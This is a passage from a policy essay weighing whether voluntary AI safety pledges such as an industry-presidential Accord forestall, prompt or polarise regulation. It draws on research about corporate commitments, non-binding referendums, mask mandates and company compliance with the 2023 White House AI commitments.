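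| Share of the promise people must believe before forestalling saves the industry anything | more than 40% | more than 60% |

The last row matters most for a distrusted industry. If people believe only half of what the companies promise, the companies would now have to promise 60 units to end the campaign, more than the 50 the law would require.

A pledge could even start a campaign that nobody would otherwise have run. If a law is worth 100 to campaigners and campaigning costs 110, they won't campaign. But if the industry then offers 3 units of safety, and this lowers the value of the law to 94 and the cost of campaigning to 90, the campaign goes ahead. The industry ends up worse off than if it had offered nothing.

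All of this depends on how much a pledge lowers the cost of a campaign. If the cost fell only from 60 to 56, 22 units would end the campaign and the earlier view would hold almost unchanged.

### An experiment that found more support for a law

Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, provide some evidence that company announcements can raise the demand for law. In two studies, they examined how a company's adoption of a politically contested practice affects public support for a law that would make the practice compulsory. They were interested in practices that companies increasingly adopt on their own, such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs, neither of which concerns AI.

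Dana and Nadler started with two competing hypotheses. After companies act, support for a law might fall because people think the private sector is managing the problem adequately, or rise because the news prompts people to see the issue as one that needs regulation. Their results suggest that announced changes to corporate practices can increase support for legislation, although the effects differed with people's political orientation. The abstract leaves out which side moved and how far. This matters for AI because announcements widen the party gap if they mainly persuade people who already favour regulation, and narrow it if they mainly persuade people who distrust government. Dana and Nadler suggest that legislators might use corporate endorsements in public information efforts, which would be most useful if companies can reach people whom officials cannot.

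Another experiment supports the opposite result, from Malhotra and colleagues. The American Sociological Association's *Exploitation, Corporate Responsibility, or State Regulation?* (2022) summarises the experiment, in which Matthew Amengual and Tim Bartley studied views on labour and environmental problems in global supply chains. In February and March 2020 they showed 4,489 American adults randomly assembled scenarios, each with a product, a problem in making it, a statement from an advocacy group, a statement from companies and a description of which companies had made it. Respondents across the political spectrum considered state intervention less important when the companies gave assurances that they were carrying out relevant reforms. Statements about the companies' ethics, charity or community work had no such effect.

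Amengual and Bartley suggest that people may give weight to corporate assurances even when they don't trust corporations, because they want somebody to deal with a distant problem and companies seem well placed to do it. If they are right, low trust in AI companies protects less against forestalling than the worked example implies.

Both sets of findings could be true, because the researchers asked about different things. The most important difference is probably how strict the law was. Malhotra and colleagues asked about laws that went well beyond the voluntary programme, while Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require what companies were already doing. News of a voluntary step could easily make a law that copies it look reasonable and a much stricter law look unnecessary. The Accord might therefore raise support for compulsory outside audits and lower support for a licensing system.

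The wording also affected what respondents could learn from the companies. In Amengual and Bartley's scenarios, as in the tuna survey, the companies' promises appeared alongside a description of the problem and a statement by campaigners. Because respondents had already been told about the problem, they could get little from the companies except reassurance. A company's announcement can alert people to an issue only if they weren't already thinking about it.

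The studies also measured different outcomes. Amengual and Bartley measured how important people thought state intervention was, while the other two teams measured support for a law. A person can consider a law less important than before and still support it.

The share of firms taking part may also matter, since support for regulation fell most in the tuna experiments when every company had joined. The American Bar Foundation's project description instead uses the example of a single company, McDonald's, giving up eggs from caged hens. News like that could remind people that other restaurants still use these eggs, whereas if the whole industry had changed, there would be no companies left to criticize.

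Some of the disagreement may come from differences between the issues. Amengual and Bartley found that support for government bans depended strongly on the problem, and was higher for scenarios involving child labour or toxic chemicals than for those involving wage theft or the overuse of natural resources. Someone who thinks caging hens is cruel may want it to stop everywhere, while someone worried about tuna stocks might reasonably accept partial protection. AI safety has elements of both, since people worry about particular misuses and about a single disaster.

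A little evidence comes from sources other than surveys. Sentient Media's *Going Cage-Free* describes an analysis of 1,617 Facebook comments on cage-free announcements by companies such as McDonald's and Dunkin'. The analysis was done by Faunalytics, a research group that works with animal advocates. Most commenters supported the change, and none wrote that it was sufficient or that no more action was needed. Faunalytics' *Impact Of Corporate Commitments On Public Attitudes* adds that the most common criticism was the long timeline. This is weak evidence against the fear that a promise instantly makes people complacent. People who felt that the companies had dealt with the matter would probably not comment, and people who complain about a slow timeline are not necessarily asking for a law.

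### The American cybersecurity framework

Liu's main example of a voluntary rule that hardened is the cybersecurity framework written by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body. A presidential order directed NIST to write the framework in 2013. NIST produced it in 2014 as voluntary guidance for privately owned infrastructure, with a common vocabulary and a flexible way of managing risk. An act of Congress the same year confirmed NIST's role but kept the standards voluntary.

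An older law already required federal agencies to account for their own security. In each agency, a chief information officer was responsible for security and an inspector general audited it every year. In 2016 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agency budgets for the White House, and the Department of Homeland Security rearranged the audit measures to match the framework. No new law or order required this. From then on, any official preparing for an audit had to think about security in the framework's terms.

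A year later, another presidential order made the framework compulsory for agencies. OMB set out what agencies had to do to implement it, and they had 90 days to report on their risks and progress. Liu says that OMB could flag or cut IT budget requests from agencies that did poorly, and that agency heads were personally responsible. According to the National Law Review, the resulting review examined 96 agencies on 76 measures. OMB's *Fiscal Year 2025 Guidance on Federal Information Security and Privacy Management Requirements* (2025) still ties agencies' performance to the framework's benchmarks.

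The government wrote the framework for private companies but made it binding mainly on itself, through audits and a budget process that existed before the framework was written. Its influence on companies was less direct. Government contractors had to follow it under purchasing rules, and Liu reports that other companies began to treat it as the default. Ohio, Iowa, Connecticut, Utah and other states gave organisations a defence against data-breach lawsuits if their security programmes followed such standards. The framework is still voluntary for private critical infrastructure as a whole.

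As a precedent for AI pledges, this case supports only part of the view. A ready-made text was useful to officials who had the power to enforce it, but in Liu's account no company had made a promise or lobbied to bind its rivals. Liu argues that the federal government could repeat the process with AI because it is a major customer. It could, for instance, buy models only from developers that have an outside auditor. That would not affect developers that have no interest in selling to the government.

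### Smoking in Japan

Japan's smoking rules are a better example of how private behaviour can become subject to penalties, and of how long this can take. In *Regulating smoking in Japan*, Arrington (2024) traces the change through court rulings, policy documents and 28 interviews.

Japan used to have few rules about where adults could smoke. The tobacco industry pioneered portable ashtrays and ran advertisements urging smokers to be considerate. According to Arrington, this emphasis on manners "obviated the need for regulations", as critics of self-regulation would expect. In 1998 a government council decided against recommending enforceable restrictions.

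Campaigners had meanwhile been pressing other businesses to limit smoking. In 1980 four people sued for more nonsmoking cars on the bullet trains. They lost in 1987, partly because smoking was so widely accepted, but the railway had added nonsmoking cars within a year of being sued. In 1996 the health ministry published non-binding guidelines recommending separate smoking areas at work. Within five years the share of workplaces taking measures against smoke rose from 37.3% to 67.6%.

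Article 25 of Japan's 2002 Health Promotion Law required managers of public facilities to "endeavor" to protect people from secondhand smoke, with no penalty if they didn't. This was a weak law rather than a pledge, but campaigners used it as people hope to use pledges. A doctor in the city of Hamamatsu persuaded a historic shrine to ban smoking on its grounds and asked it to cite Article 25, without mentioning that the article demands only an effort. In 2005 a court ruled that the article did not oblige the government to act against smoke in taxis, but the court recognised the health risks. Most taxis had banned smoking by the end of the decade.

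Parliament revised the law in 2018. The change took effect in April 2020, eighteen years after the clause with no penalty, and anyone who smokes outside a designated room in most offices, restaurants and other businesses now risks a fine of up to 300,000 yen (about $2,800).

Several things helped the rules pass. Plaintiffs in the lawsuits argued that smoke violated nonsmokers' rights, and smoke-free trains, taxis and restaurants made smoking indoors seem less normal. Japan had joined the World Health Organization (WHO) tobacco treaty, and in 2017 a WHO official brought the health minister a letter urging a complete indoor ban before the Tokyo Olympics. Smoking had also declined, with the share of Japanese men who smoked falling from nearly half around 2000 to 27% by the time Arrington wrote. A pro-tobacco league of nearly 300 lawmakers, about three-quarters of the ruling party's members of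 parliament, opposed the rules. The opponents won an exemption for existing small bars and restaurants, and the national law restricted smoking in only 45% of the capital's bars and restaurants. A stricter ordinance that Tokyo adopted the same summer covered 84%.

The voluntary steps that helped prepare the way for smoke-free laws came from railways, taxi companies and restaurant chains, which sold no cigarettes and lost little by going smoke-free. The tobacco industry's own campaign for good manners delayed the law. If AI follows this pattern, a developer's pledge may do less to prepare the way for law than a decision by banks or hospitals to stop buying models that no outsider has checked.

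### Whether these are just the success stories

Both precedents were chosen because they ended in law, so they can't show whether voluntary rules help bring law about. Binding rules usually have a voluntary one somewhere before them. To learn whether the voluntary rules help, a researcher would have to start with all the voluntary rules of some earlier year, count how many became law, and compare the result with what happened on similar problems where nobody had made any promises.

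Voluntary principles that never became law are easy to find, and Liu describes one example. In 2012 the Obama administration published a Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, a voluntary set of principles giving people more control over their data. Obama said he wanted Congress to turn them into law, and in 2015 his administration drafted a bill that would have let the Federal Trade Commission enforce them. Industry said the draft would obstruct innovation, while consumer advocates said it was full of loopholes and would override stronger state laws. No member of Congress sponsored the bill or formally introduced it.

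Even when a law follows a pledge, the pledge may not have helped bring it about. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* warns that legislation may explain some of the surges in corporate promises about eggs. Ten American states have banned battery cages or restricted the sale of eggs from caged hens in recent years. A company that expects such a law has good reason to announce the change early and take credit for it. In Japan, the treaty, the Olympics and the fall in smoking might have produced the 2018 law without any voluntary bans.

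Supporters can reply that they claim only that a pledge makes a law easier to obtain when some other force is pushing for it, not that most pledges become law. In Liu's explanation of the two American cases, the executive branch could impose the cybersecurity framework on agencies because it controlled their audits and budgets, but it had no similar hold over Facebook or Google, so the privacy principles depended on Congress. The Japanese case also shows more than a sequence of events, because campaigners used the toothless clause to obtain smoking bans. Dana and Nadler's finding doesn't depend on a selection of historical successes, though it concerns opinion rather than legislation.

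This reply shows that a voluntary rule can help produce a binding one, but it gives little evidence of how often that happens. It could also become an excuse, since supporters can explain any failure afterward by saying that the pressure was too weak. The privacy bill and the cybersecurity framework also differed in other ways; for example, privacy was more politically divisive. A fairer test would name the source of pressure in advance, as Liu has done for AI by pointing to government purchasing. His explanation gains support if federal agencies start to demand the outside audits that the Accord's signatories promised, and loses some if agencies keep buying models without those audits even though they could refuse.

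## The view that pledges harden both sides, and what non-binding votes and rules show

People can also quarrel over a pledge while they wait to see whether it becomes law. On this view, a pledge leaves the dispute open because neither side has won, and it gives both sides a new document to argue about. A law, by contrast, creates a losing side that has to adapt to it or organise a repeal.

The Accord suits this purpose well because its cautious wording about future legislation can be read as either a step towards a law or a reason not to pass one. People can also learn from a signing where their own side stands. A Republican who had never thought about AI audits might learn that a Republican president wants them to be voluntary, while a Democrat might learn from Senator Warren that voluntary audits aren't good enough.

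Differences in trust could divide people even if a pledge angers nobody. Using the numbers from the first worked example, suppose two voters both value a safety law at 100, and the companies then promise 20 units of safety. One voter believes the promise and now values the law at 60, which is no more than a campaign costs. The other doesn't believe it and still values the law at 100.

A pledge widens the gap between the parties if most trusting voters belong to one of them. If both parties have the same share of trusting voters, it divides each party internally without changing the gap. Dana and Nadler found that the effects of company announcements differed with people's political orientation, which makes it plausible that trusting voters are split unevenly between the parties.

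The best evidence on this view comes from non-binding public mandates on issues other than AI. These are public votes, ordinances or orders that state what should be done but either create no legal duty or carry no penalty.

### Independence votes without legal force

Regional movements sometimes hold independence votes that the central government refuses to recognise. Kosienkowski (2026) observes that such votes are unlikely to have any legal effect and proposes seven other motives for holding them. The Loop's *Statehood, referendums, and the plebiscitarian myth* classes the 2017 Catalan vote as a "leverage" referendum, in which organisers use a show of popular support as a bargaining tool. These organisers want the dispute to continue until the government negotiates.

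In *The efficacy of unofficial referendums as regionalisation and independence protest events*, the political scientist Louis Stockwell studied whether unofficial referendums succeed. He examined five votes in Catalonia, Venice, Lombardy and South Tyrol, with Scotland's official referendum for comparison. The label "independence" is a little loose, because Giovannini and Vampa, in *Towards a new era of regionalism in Italy*, describe the votes that Lombardy and Veneto held in October 2017 as autonomy referendums. A resident could vote yes without wanting to leave Italy.

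Stockwell used an interrupted time series, in which a researcher takes something that pollsters measure regularly, extends its trend from before an event, and compares that projection with what actually happened. Suppose 20% of people call independence a major issue, and the share has been rising by half a point a month. Without a vote, it would reach 26% after a year. If a vote takes place and the share jumps to 35% but is back at 26% a year later, the vote's effect has faded completely. Someone who compared only the first and last figures would wrongly attribute a lasting rise of 6 points to the vote. If the share is still 33% after a year, 7 points of the vote's effect remain.

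Stockwell also looked at Wales and the Basque Country, which have sovereignty movements but had not held such votes. This comparison helps rule out other causes, such as a recession or a change of government, which would probably have raised interest there too.

Salience spiked during and immediately after the campaigns for both official and unofficial votes. How much of the rise lasted varied by place. Stockwell suggests that this may depend on turnout and the underlying strength of regional parties and interest groups. *Contesting regional sovereignty from below* (2024), a later conference paper on Catalonia, Veneto, Lombardy and Scotland, similarly reports that unofficial votes can raise national salience in the short term and sometimes for longer.

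Six votes are too few to separate the effect of regional party strength from that of turnout, since the two probably go together. The explanation based on regional parties is still plausible, because a party with seats and staff can keep raising the subject after press coverage ends.

The Spanish government's response also complicates the Catalan case. The Loop's *Divided by sovereignty claims* describes harsh repercussions from the state after the 2017 vote. An interrupted time series can't separate the effect of a vote from that of a crackdown at the same time. If the government had ignored the vote, salience might have faded much faster.

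The results are about salience. Stockwell also set out to map voters' positions, but the published summary gives no finding on polarisation. The University of Warwick's *Louis Stockwell* page lists a 2025 article on the "unsettling effect" of such votes, but a vote can unsettle an issue without polarising voters. People can talk about independence much more than before while the same proportion want it.

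Laia Balcells, Lesley-Ann Daniels and Alexander Kuo compared social polarisation in Scotland, which held a vote with London's agreement, Catalonia, which held one without Madrid's, and Northern Ireland, which has a long-standing territorial conflict. According to The Loop, the levels were strikingly similar. If a vote without legal force were a powerful source of hostility, Catalonia would probably have been more polarised than the other two. However, Northern Ireland has had decades of violence, and similar levels today could have followed very different changes over time. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence against the view that pledges harden both sides.

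### Referendums on Europe

A larger comparison, *Game Changers* (Hutter, 2025), does measure polarisation in 87 public debates about European integration in six countries between the early 1970s and 2016. Twelve of these debates included a national referendum.

Trained coders read one quality newspaper per country and recorded who took what position on which issue, scoring each position from −1 for rejection to +1 for approval. This produced about 17,000 coded statements. Hutter measured salience by the number of articles per day, and polarisation by an index from 0 to 1 that rises as the people and organisations in the news take more opposed positions. Hutter also measured the share of statements from people outside the government.

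All three were higher on average in the debates with a referendum. This doesn't mean that the referendums raised them, because governments may be more likely to hold referendums on subjects that already divide people. Hutter therefore also compared the weeks around each vote with earlier stages of the same debate, such as the start of negotiations or the signing of a treaty:

| | Earlier stages | Weeks around the vote | Debates in which it rose |
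|---|---|---|---|
| Salience (articles per day) | 0.72 | 3.40 | 12 of 12 |
| Statements from outside the government | 51% | 73% | 10 of 12 |
| Disagreement within parties (index) | 0.26 | 0.44 | 9 of 12 |
| Polarisation (index) | 0.19 | 0.26 | 5 of 12 |

Salience rose in every case, more than fourfold on average, while polarisation rose in fewer than half. The debates that led to referendums already scored 0.19 before the campaign, compared with an average of 0.10 for all 87 debates. This suggests that much of the difference between debates with and without a vote predated the campaign.

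The five debates that became more polarised were France's on the first enlargement of the European Community (1972), Switzerland's on a free trade agreement (1972), Austria's on joining the European Union (1994), Sweden's on the euro (2003) and Britain's on leaving the European Union (2016). In all five, radical left or right parties became more visible during the campaign. In France's 2005 referendum on the European constitution, radical parties received less attention as the vote approached, and polarisation did not increase. Perhaps a vote polarises a debate mainly when radical parties can exploit it, though Hutter warns that the sample is too small for strong conclusions.

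These results don't apply directly to a non-binding declaration. The referendums decided the outcome, so people had more reason to fight over them. The index is also based on newspapers, which report what politicians and organisations say, so it doesn't measure how far apart ordinary voters were or how much they disliked one another.

### Brexit

Britain's 2016 Brexit referendum looks like the obvious example of a non-binding vote that hardened both sides. It was legally advisory, but the prime minister, David Cameron, told voters that the decision would be final. Brexit then remained central to British politics for several years and through the next two general elections (Buisseret and Van Weelden, *Pandora's Ballot Box*, 2022).

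By Hutter's measures, the debate was covered extremely heavily but was not unusually polarised. It had the highest combined score of all 87 debates, mostly because it received about 2.5 articles a day, against an average of 0.4. Its polarisation score was 0.18, less than half that of Sweden's debate on the euro. This index can't measure much of the bitterness that people remember. Long after the vote, many Britons still called themselves Leavers or Remainers, and some disliked the other group as much as they disagreed with it, a dislike that political scientists call affective polarisation.

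The new camps did not match the old parties. In polling that Buisseret and Van Weelden cite, about 65% of Labour supporters had voted Remain, so measuring only the distance between Labour and Conservative voters would have missed part of the new division. Oliver found that participants often recalled Scotland's independence vote as a hopeful moment, but recalled confusion and mistrust around the EU referendum. Remain voters in particular often questioned the legitimacy of the process. Voters faced similar kinds of question in both referendums, so a yes-or-no vote evidently doesn't have to leave as much resentment as the EU referendum did.

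Researchers also disagree about what form polarisation took in this period. Caldwell sets out three accounts in a thesis on British opinion: voters' opinions may have moved apart, voters may have sorted themselves into parties that matched opinions they already held, or party loyalty may have come first, with politically engaged voters adopting their leaders' positions. The last account is the most relevant to AI pledges, since few people had a settled opinion on outside auditors before a president endorsed them.

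The Brexit referendum is weaker support for the hardening view than it seems, because the government carried out the result. Leaving the European Union changed people's rights to live and work abroad, and those who had voted against it lost something they valued. The vote's non-binding status mattered mainly because it let opponents argue that Parliament could still ignore the result or hold another vote. An accord that changes nobody's rights gives people much less to resent.

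### How a vote that binds nobody can divide the parties

Buisseret and Van Weelden built a formal model of how such votes prolong disputes. Two parties, Left and Right, disagree about an old issue such as taxes, and each follows the majority of its own supporters. A new measure then comes up. Its average value is b<sub>R</sub> + γ to Right's supporters and b<sub>L</sub> + γ to Left's, where γ is a shift in opinion that nobody can observe until the public votes. People vote for the measure if its value to them is positive.

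A binding vote forces both parties to accept the result, so the next election is about taxes again. A non-binding vote only reveals γ, and each party then does what its own supporters turn out to want. For example, let b<sub>R</sub> be −1 and b<sub>L</sub> be −5, so that before the vote everyone expects both parties' supporters to oppose the measure. There are three possible results:

| Shift in opinion (γ) | Most Right supporters | Most Left supporters | The next election is about |
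|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Oppose the measure | Oppose the measure | Taxes |
| From 1 to just under 5 | Favour it | Oppose it | Taxes and the measure |
| 5 or more | Favour it | Favour it | Taxes |

Somewhere between 1 and 5, the electorate switches from opposing the measure to favouring it. A result close to 50–50 must therefore fall in the middle row, and it leaves the parties fighting over something they used to agree on. Nigel Farage, then leader of the UK Independence Party, said in May 2016 that a 52–48 vote would be unfinished business. After his own side won by almost exactly that margin, he called it the greatest democratic mandate ever seen.

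A non-binding vote can also move policy away from what most people want. In this model, that can happen when the parties agreed beforehand and opinion has shifted enough that most of one party's supporters, but not most voters overall, favor the measure.

Suppose 100 people vote according to policy, 60 of them Left supporters and 40 Right. In the referendum, 20 Left supporters and 22 Right supporters back the measure, so it loses 58 to 42. Without the referendum, both parties would have rejected the measure, as the majority wished. But Right learns from the result that most of its own supporters want the measure, so the party adopts it. Suppose also that most people care more about the measure than about taxes. At the next election, 18 Left supporters switch to Right and 16 Right supporters switch to Left, which raises Right's total from 40 to 42.

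Right is still behind, but the result is uncertain because the model includes voters who ignore policy. If they are a quarter of the electorate and every split among them is equally likely, Right's chance of winning rises from 20% to 26%. The chance that an unpopular measure passes therefore rises from zero to 26%, and the less popular tax policy also becomes more likely.

The opposite can happen too. If the vote reveals that most people want something both parties had rejected, at least one party takes it up. Buisseret and Van Weelden find that when the parties already disagree about the measure, a vote always brings policy on it closer to what the majority wants, though it may move policy on the old issue further away.

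A party with fewer supporters sometimes gains from calling a non-binding vote because the vote may split its stronger opponent. Buisseret and Van Weelden mention California's Republicans, who promoted a ban on affirmative action in 1996 to divide Democratic support for President Clinton. The tactic works less well when the parties are far apart on the old issue, since fewer people are willing to switch parties.

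All of this depends on the vote revealing what people think. When six executives sign an accord, politicians learn what the companies will accept but nothing about what voters think. The model therefore doesn't predict that a pledge will divide parties that had agreed. An unexpected opinion poll about the pledge might divide them, if party leaders believed it.

### Non-binding votes that did settle something

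Many advisory votes have ended the argument they were about, or at least produced a decision. Norway held an unusually large number when its government asked municipalities to consider merging. Folkestad, Klausen and colleagues (2019), in *When do consultative referendums improve democracy*, studied 221 of these local votes from 2014 to 2017. The results were not binding, but councils went against them in only 14% of cases.

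Folkestad and colleagues also cite survey experiments on national advisory votes, in which most citizens thought the government should follow the result. How strongly they thought so depended on turnout, the size of the majority and whether they agreed with the winning side. This last factor supports the hardening view, because winners and losers will tend to disagree about how much weight a non-binding result deserves. High turnout and a large majority make the result harder for losers to dismiss.

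Some issues also become less prominent after a vote. In *Referendums of Morality*, Stockwell applied the same time-series method to nine referendums on moral questions and found, contrary to expectations, that they had a comparatively settling effect on salience over the short to medium term. Stockwell looks closely at Ireland's 2018 vote on abortion and Australia's 2017 vote on same-sex marriage, and suggests that these issues may fade because politicians present them as private matters that enter politics only temporarily.

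Another explanation fits the Australian case at least as well. Australia's vote was a postal survey with no legal force, but Parliament changed the law within weeks. Once same-sex couples could marry, the campaign for marriage had no reason to continue. In Catalonia, the organisers could not deliver the independence their supporters had voted for. If this explanation is right, whether a non-binding declaration settles a dispute depends less on its legal status than on whether somebody carries it out soon. For AI pledges, the equivalent would be companies hiring the auditors on time.

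Stockwell's own explanation is less encouraging for AI companies, because few people would call the risk of a model breaking into a hospital's computers a private matter, and politicians could hardly ask voters to treat it as one.

### Rules without penalties

Governments can also issue rules that they don't enforce. Jacobs, Ohinmaa and colleagues (2020), in *The enforcement of statewide mask wearing mandates to prevent COVID-19*, documented orders by 33 American governors between April and August 2020. Many carried penalties, but police officers strongly preferred explaining the rules to fining people. Lyons and Fowler (2021), in *Is It Still a Mandate If We Don’t Enforce It*, report that New Mexico's governor told the police to enforce her order aggressively, while Kansas's legislature barred the use of criminal penalties to enforce such orders.

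*In Idaho, Republicans' support for mask mandates falls if they are enforced*, by Fowler and Lyons, measured how a penalty affects support for a rule. In late 2020, Idaho had no statewide mask mandate, and politicians were arguing over whether to have one. A survey of 1,000 residents asked some whether they would support a mandate, and the others whether they would support the same mandate with a possible fine. Support was 57.9% without the fine and 51.2% with it.

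Nearly all of the difference came from Republicans. With a fine, their estimated probability of strongly supporting the mandate fell from 23% to 11%, and their probability of strongly opposing it rose from 52% to 71%. Strong Democrats supported the mandate either way, so the party gap was smaller without a fine.

This is the most direct evidence here on whether the lack of a penalty hardens opinion, and it goes against that view. But if about 500 people answered each version, chance alone could produce a difference of about 6 points, only slightly less than the overall drop of 6.7. The fine would also have fallen on the respondents themselves, and the same Republicans might not mind a law that fines OpenAI for skipping an audit.

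The survey covered rules that did not exist yet, so it can't show whether people lose patience after living under an unenforced rule. They might, since Fowler and Lyons mention earlier research in which people saw voluntary mask policies as unfair and the policies contributed to the stigma around masks. When the state doesn't enforce a rule, neighbours and shop assistants may end up confronting people who disagree with it.

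*Mask Wearing as Cultural Behavior*, a survey across 45 states, found that people living under a mandate tended to regard it as an infringement of their freedom. Conservatives were more likely to see mask wearing that way, and liberals to see it as a civic duty. The survey doesn't separate mandates that the police enforced from those they ignored, so it can't settle whether non-binding rules harden both sides.

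Other incidents from the period are weaker evidence. Opponents of mandates burned masks in front of Idaho's Capitol, and the state's House of Representatives passed a bill to ban local mandates, which died in a Senate committee. These events show that some people cared a great deal, but not how many, or whether a strictly enforced rule would have provoked fewer of them.

Toyoake, a city in central Japan, is another case that people could easily over-interpret. In September 2025 its council voted 12 to 7 to pass an ordinance that asks residents to limit their leisure smartphone use to two hours a day, with no penalty for exceeding the limit. The vote followed early opposition that partly softened.

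This case gives some support to both views. The non-binding ordinance started an argument about whether a city should tell people how to use their phones, but opposition softened without a repeal, perhaps because people saw that nobody would check. The evidence is limited, though, because the council vote shows the opinions of only 19 councillors, and people who complain to a city hall feel more strongly than those who don't. Determining whether the ordinance divided Toyoake would have required polling the same residents before and after it, preferably with a similar city for comparison.

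### How closely the Accord resembles these cases

An AI pledge lacks a legal duty, as these votes and rules do, but it differs from them in most other ways:

| | Who speaks | Did the public take part? | Were there two sides to join? | Did a campaign come first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referendum on Europe | Voters | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unofficial independence vote | Those voters who choose to take part | In part | Yes | Yes |
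| Mask order or phone ordinance | Elected officials | No, but they have to follow the rule | Yes, for and against | No formal campaign |
| The Accord | Six companies and a president | No | Not clearly | No |

Voters in a referendum can claim to speak for the public. Even an unofficial vote has some of this authority, although less if opponents stay away. Many did in Catalonia, where turnout was 43%, according to Revista IDEES. The companies that signed the Accord spoke only for themselves, and critics can dismiss them as interested parties.

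Trump's signature is different because it gives voters a partisan reason to like or dislike the text. But the Biden administration announced very similar voluntary commitments in 2023, so a Democrat who rejects the Accord because companies can't regulate themselves has to explain why Biden started with the same method. This might keep the two sides from hardening as much, but people have quite likely forgotten the earlier pledge.

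Taking part in a vote probably matters a good deal for polarisation. Someone who voted Leave may feel obliged to defend that choice, and the result put about half of voters on the losing side. The public did not vote on the Accord, so neither effect applies to it.

Participation also creates the mandate that people later fight over. Many Norwegian municipalities held a referendum after already surveying their residents. When Folkestad and colleagues asked officials about this, 64% considered it an important argument that a survey gives no political mandate because not everybody is asked. A private agreement gives even less of a mandate. The Accord also requires nothing of ordinary people, unlike a mask order, so it is unlikely to cause arguments in shops.

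A referendum gives people two labels that everyone understands. People who dislike the Accord share no such label. Some want a strict law, some want the companies to stop building frontier models, and some think even voluntary audits burden American business, so they would have trouble forming one camp. Party labels could fill that gap if Democrats and Republicans came to disagree about AI, which would make it much more plausible that pledges harden both sides.

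Stockwell found that salience spiked during and immediately after campaigns, and Hutter found it highest in the weeks around the vote. Campaigns bring speeches, debates and leaflets, and force parties to take a position. The Accord went from a conversation at a state dinner to a signed document within days, without such a campaign.

Because of these differences, only some of the findings apply to the Accord. Stockwell's suggestion about what makes attention last should apply reasonably well, because it depends more on organisations than on ballots. The Accord could stay in the news for a year if campaign groups and legislators keep asking whether the auditors exist. Otherwise it will probably fade. Hutter's main result also applies, as a warning against assuming that more attention means more polarisation. If campaigns that decided a country's place in Europe polarised fewer than half of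 the debates, there is no obvious reason to expect a signing ceremony to polarise debate on its own.

The hostility between Leavers and Remainers is a poor guide to the effects of AI safety pledges, because it followed a national vote with real consequences. The model of non-binding referendums also applies poorly to pledges, because a pledge provides no information about the public.

Republicans in Idaho objected much more to a mandate once it came with a fine. If Americans react similarly to AI rules, a voluntary accord could keep the party gap fairly small while it stays voluntary, and the gap could widen when Congress debates penalties. Someone looking for polarisation right after the signing would then be too early, and might later blame the law for a disagreement that the Accord had only postponed. A pollster could test this now by asking half of a sample about compulsory audits and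 the other half about the same audits with fines for the company.

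## Whether it matters that pledges are kept

People disagree about how much it affects the political debate whether companies keep their pledges. One view is that audiences respond to the announcement and few people check afterwards, so a company that quietly lets its promise lapse keeps whatever political benefit the signing brought. The opposite view is that audiences respond to conduct, so news of a broken pledge revives the demand for a law and lets campaigners argue that the voluntary approach has been tried and has failed.

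In the worked example from earlier, 20 units of voluntary safety ended the campaign for a law. A breach of the pledge reopens the dispute only if it is both large and visible. Suppose the companies promise 20 units and deliver 5. A law is then worth 90 to the public, far more than the 60 that a campaign costs, so campaigners should start again as soon as they find out. If they never find out, the companies lose nothing by the breach. Some breaches wouldn't matter even if everyone knew about them. If the companies had promised 30 units and delivered 20, the law would add only 60, no more than the campaign costs, so the public would still have no reason to campaign.

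### How far companies kept the 2023 commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments, 15 of them in 2023 and Apple in July 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording, and gave a company one point for each indicator it met. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team discussed the rest. The team used only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

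Amazon's score on the promise to protect model weights shows how the rubric works:

| Indicator | What the researchers found | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity practices for model weights | Amazon describes how it secures weights on its cloud service | 1 |
| A programme to detect threats from insiders | No evidence specific to Nova, Amazon's main family of models | 0 |
| Access to weights only for staff who need it | No evidence of such a limit | 0 |

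Amazon therefore got one point out of three, or 33%. Points required public evidence, and the researchers found none that Amazon limits which employees can access its model weights, though a company that runs one of the world's largest cloud services probably does. Cohere came closer on the third indicator. It had published a statement that only authorised employees could access its cloud infrastructure and other sensitive tools. The researchers still gave it no point, because securing cloud infrastructure is not the same as securing weights.

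Treating silence as failure is harsh, since only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, asked the companies to publish anything. Wang and colleagues reply that the promises were public and that the companies had themselves spoken in favour of transparency. The rule is also fair because every company can raise its own score by publishing more. The researchers accept that a company may keep quiet about security to avoid helping thieves. However, at least one company had published enough to earn the point for each of the three indicators on weights, so the others could probably disclose something too. Public evidence is also the right thing to measure when studying how pledges affect public debate, because voters and legislators can't respond to safeguards they have no way of knowing about.

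Scores can also be too high. Cohere's main models produce neither sound nor images, so it automatically got all four points for marking AI-generated sound and images. Without those indicators it would have earned 9 points out of 26. The researchers also gave credit for any constructive step, even if the same company did something that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child protection organisations, although the researchers point out that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

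| Signed in | Scores | Average reported for the group |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% | 69.0% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Cohere 43%, Adobe 37%, Palantir 37%, Scale AI 37%, Stability AI 37% | 44.6% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% | 13.3% |

Wang and colleagues give the average for all 16 companies as 52% in the abstract on the journal's website, 54% in the abstract of the published article and 53.3% in the article's results. The individual company scores add up to 252 points out of 480, or 52.5%, while an average of 53.3% would require 256. The four-point difference is in the September group, whose listed scores average about 43% instead of 44.6%. The discrepancy is too small to matter, and 53% is a fair overall figure.

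The companies did worst on model weights. Wang and colleagues give an average score of 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results, but only the lower figure is possible. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero and the other five got at most two points out of three, so the total could not exceed 10 points out of 48, or 21%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft got two points each, and Amazon and Google got one each, for a total of 8 out of 48, or 17%.

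The researchers suggest that the July signatories scored higher than later ones because their practices already fitted the commitments better, not because they took the promises more seriously. Inflection's score supports this explanation, since it signed in July but scored below the September average. The other six July companies are the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes guidance on carrying out such commitments. The high scores are therefore probably due to the companies' size and existing safety work, and the signing date explains little beyond that.

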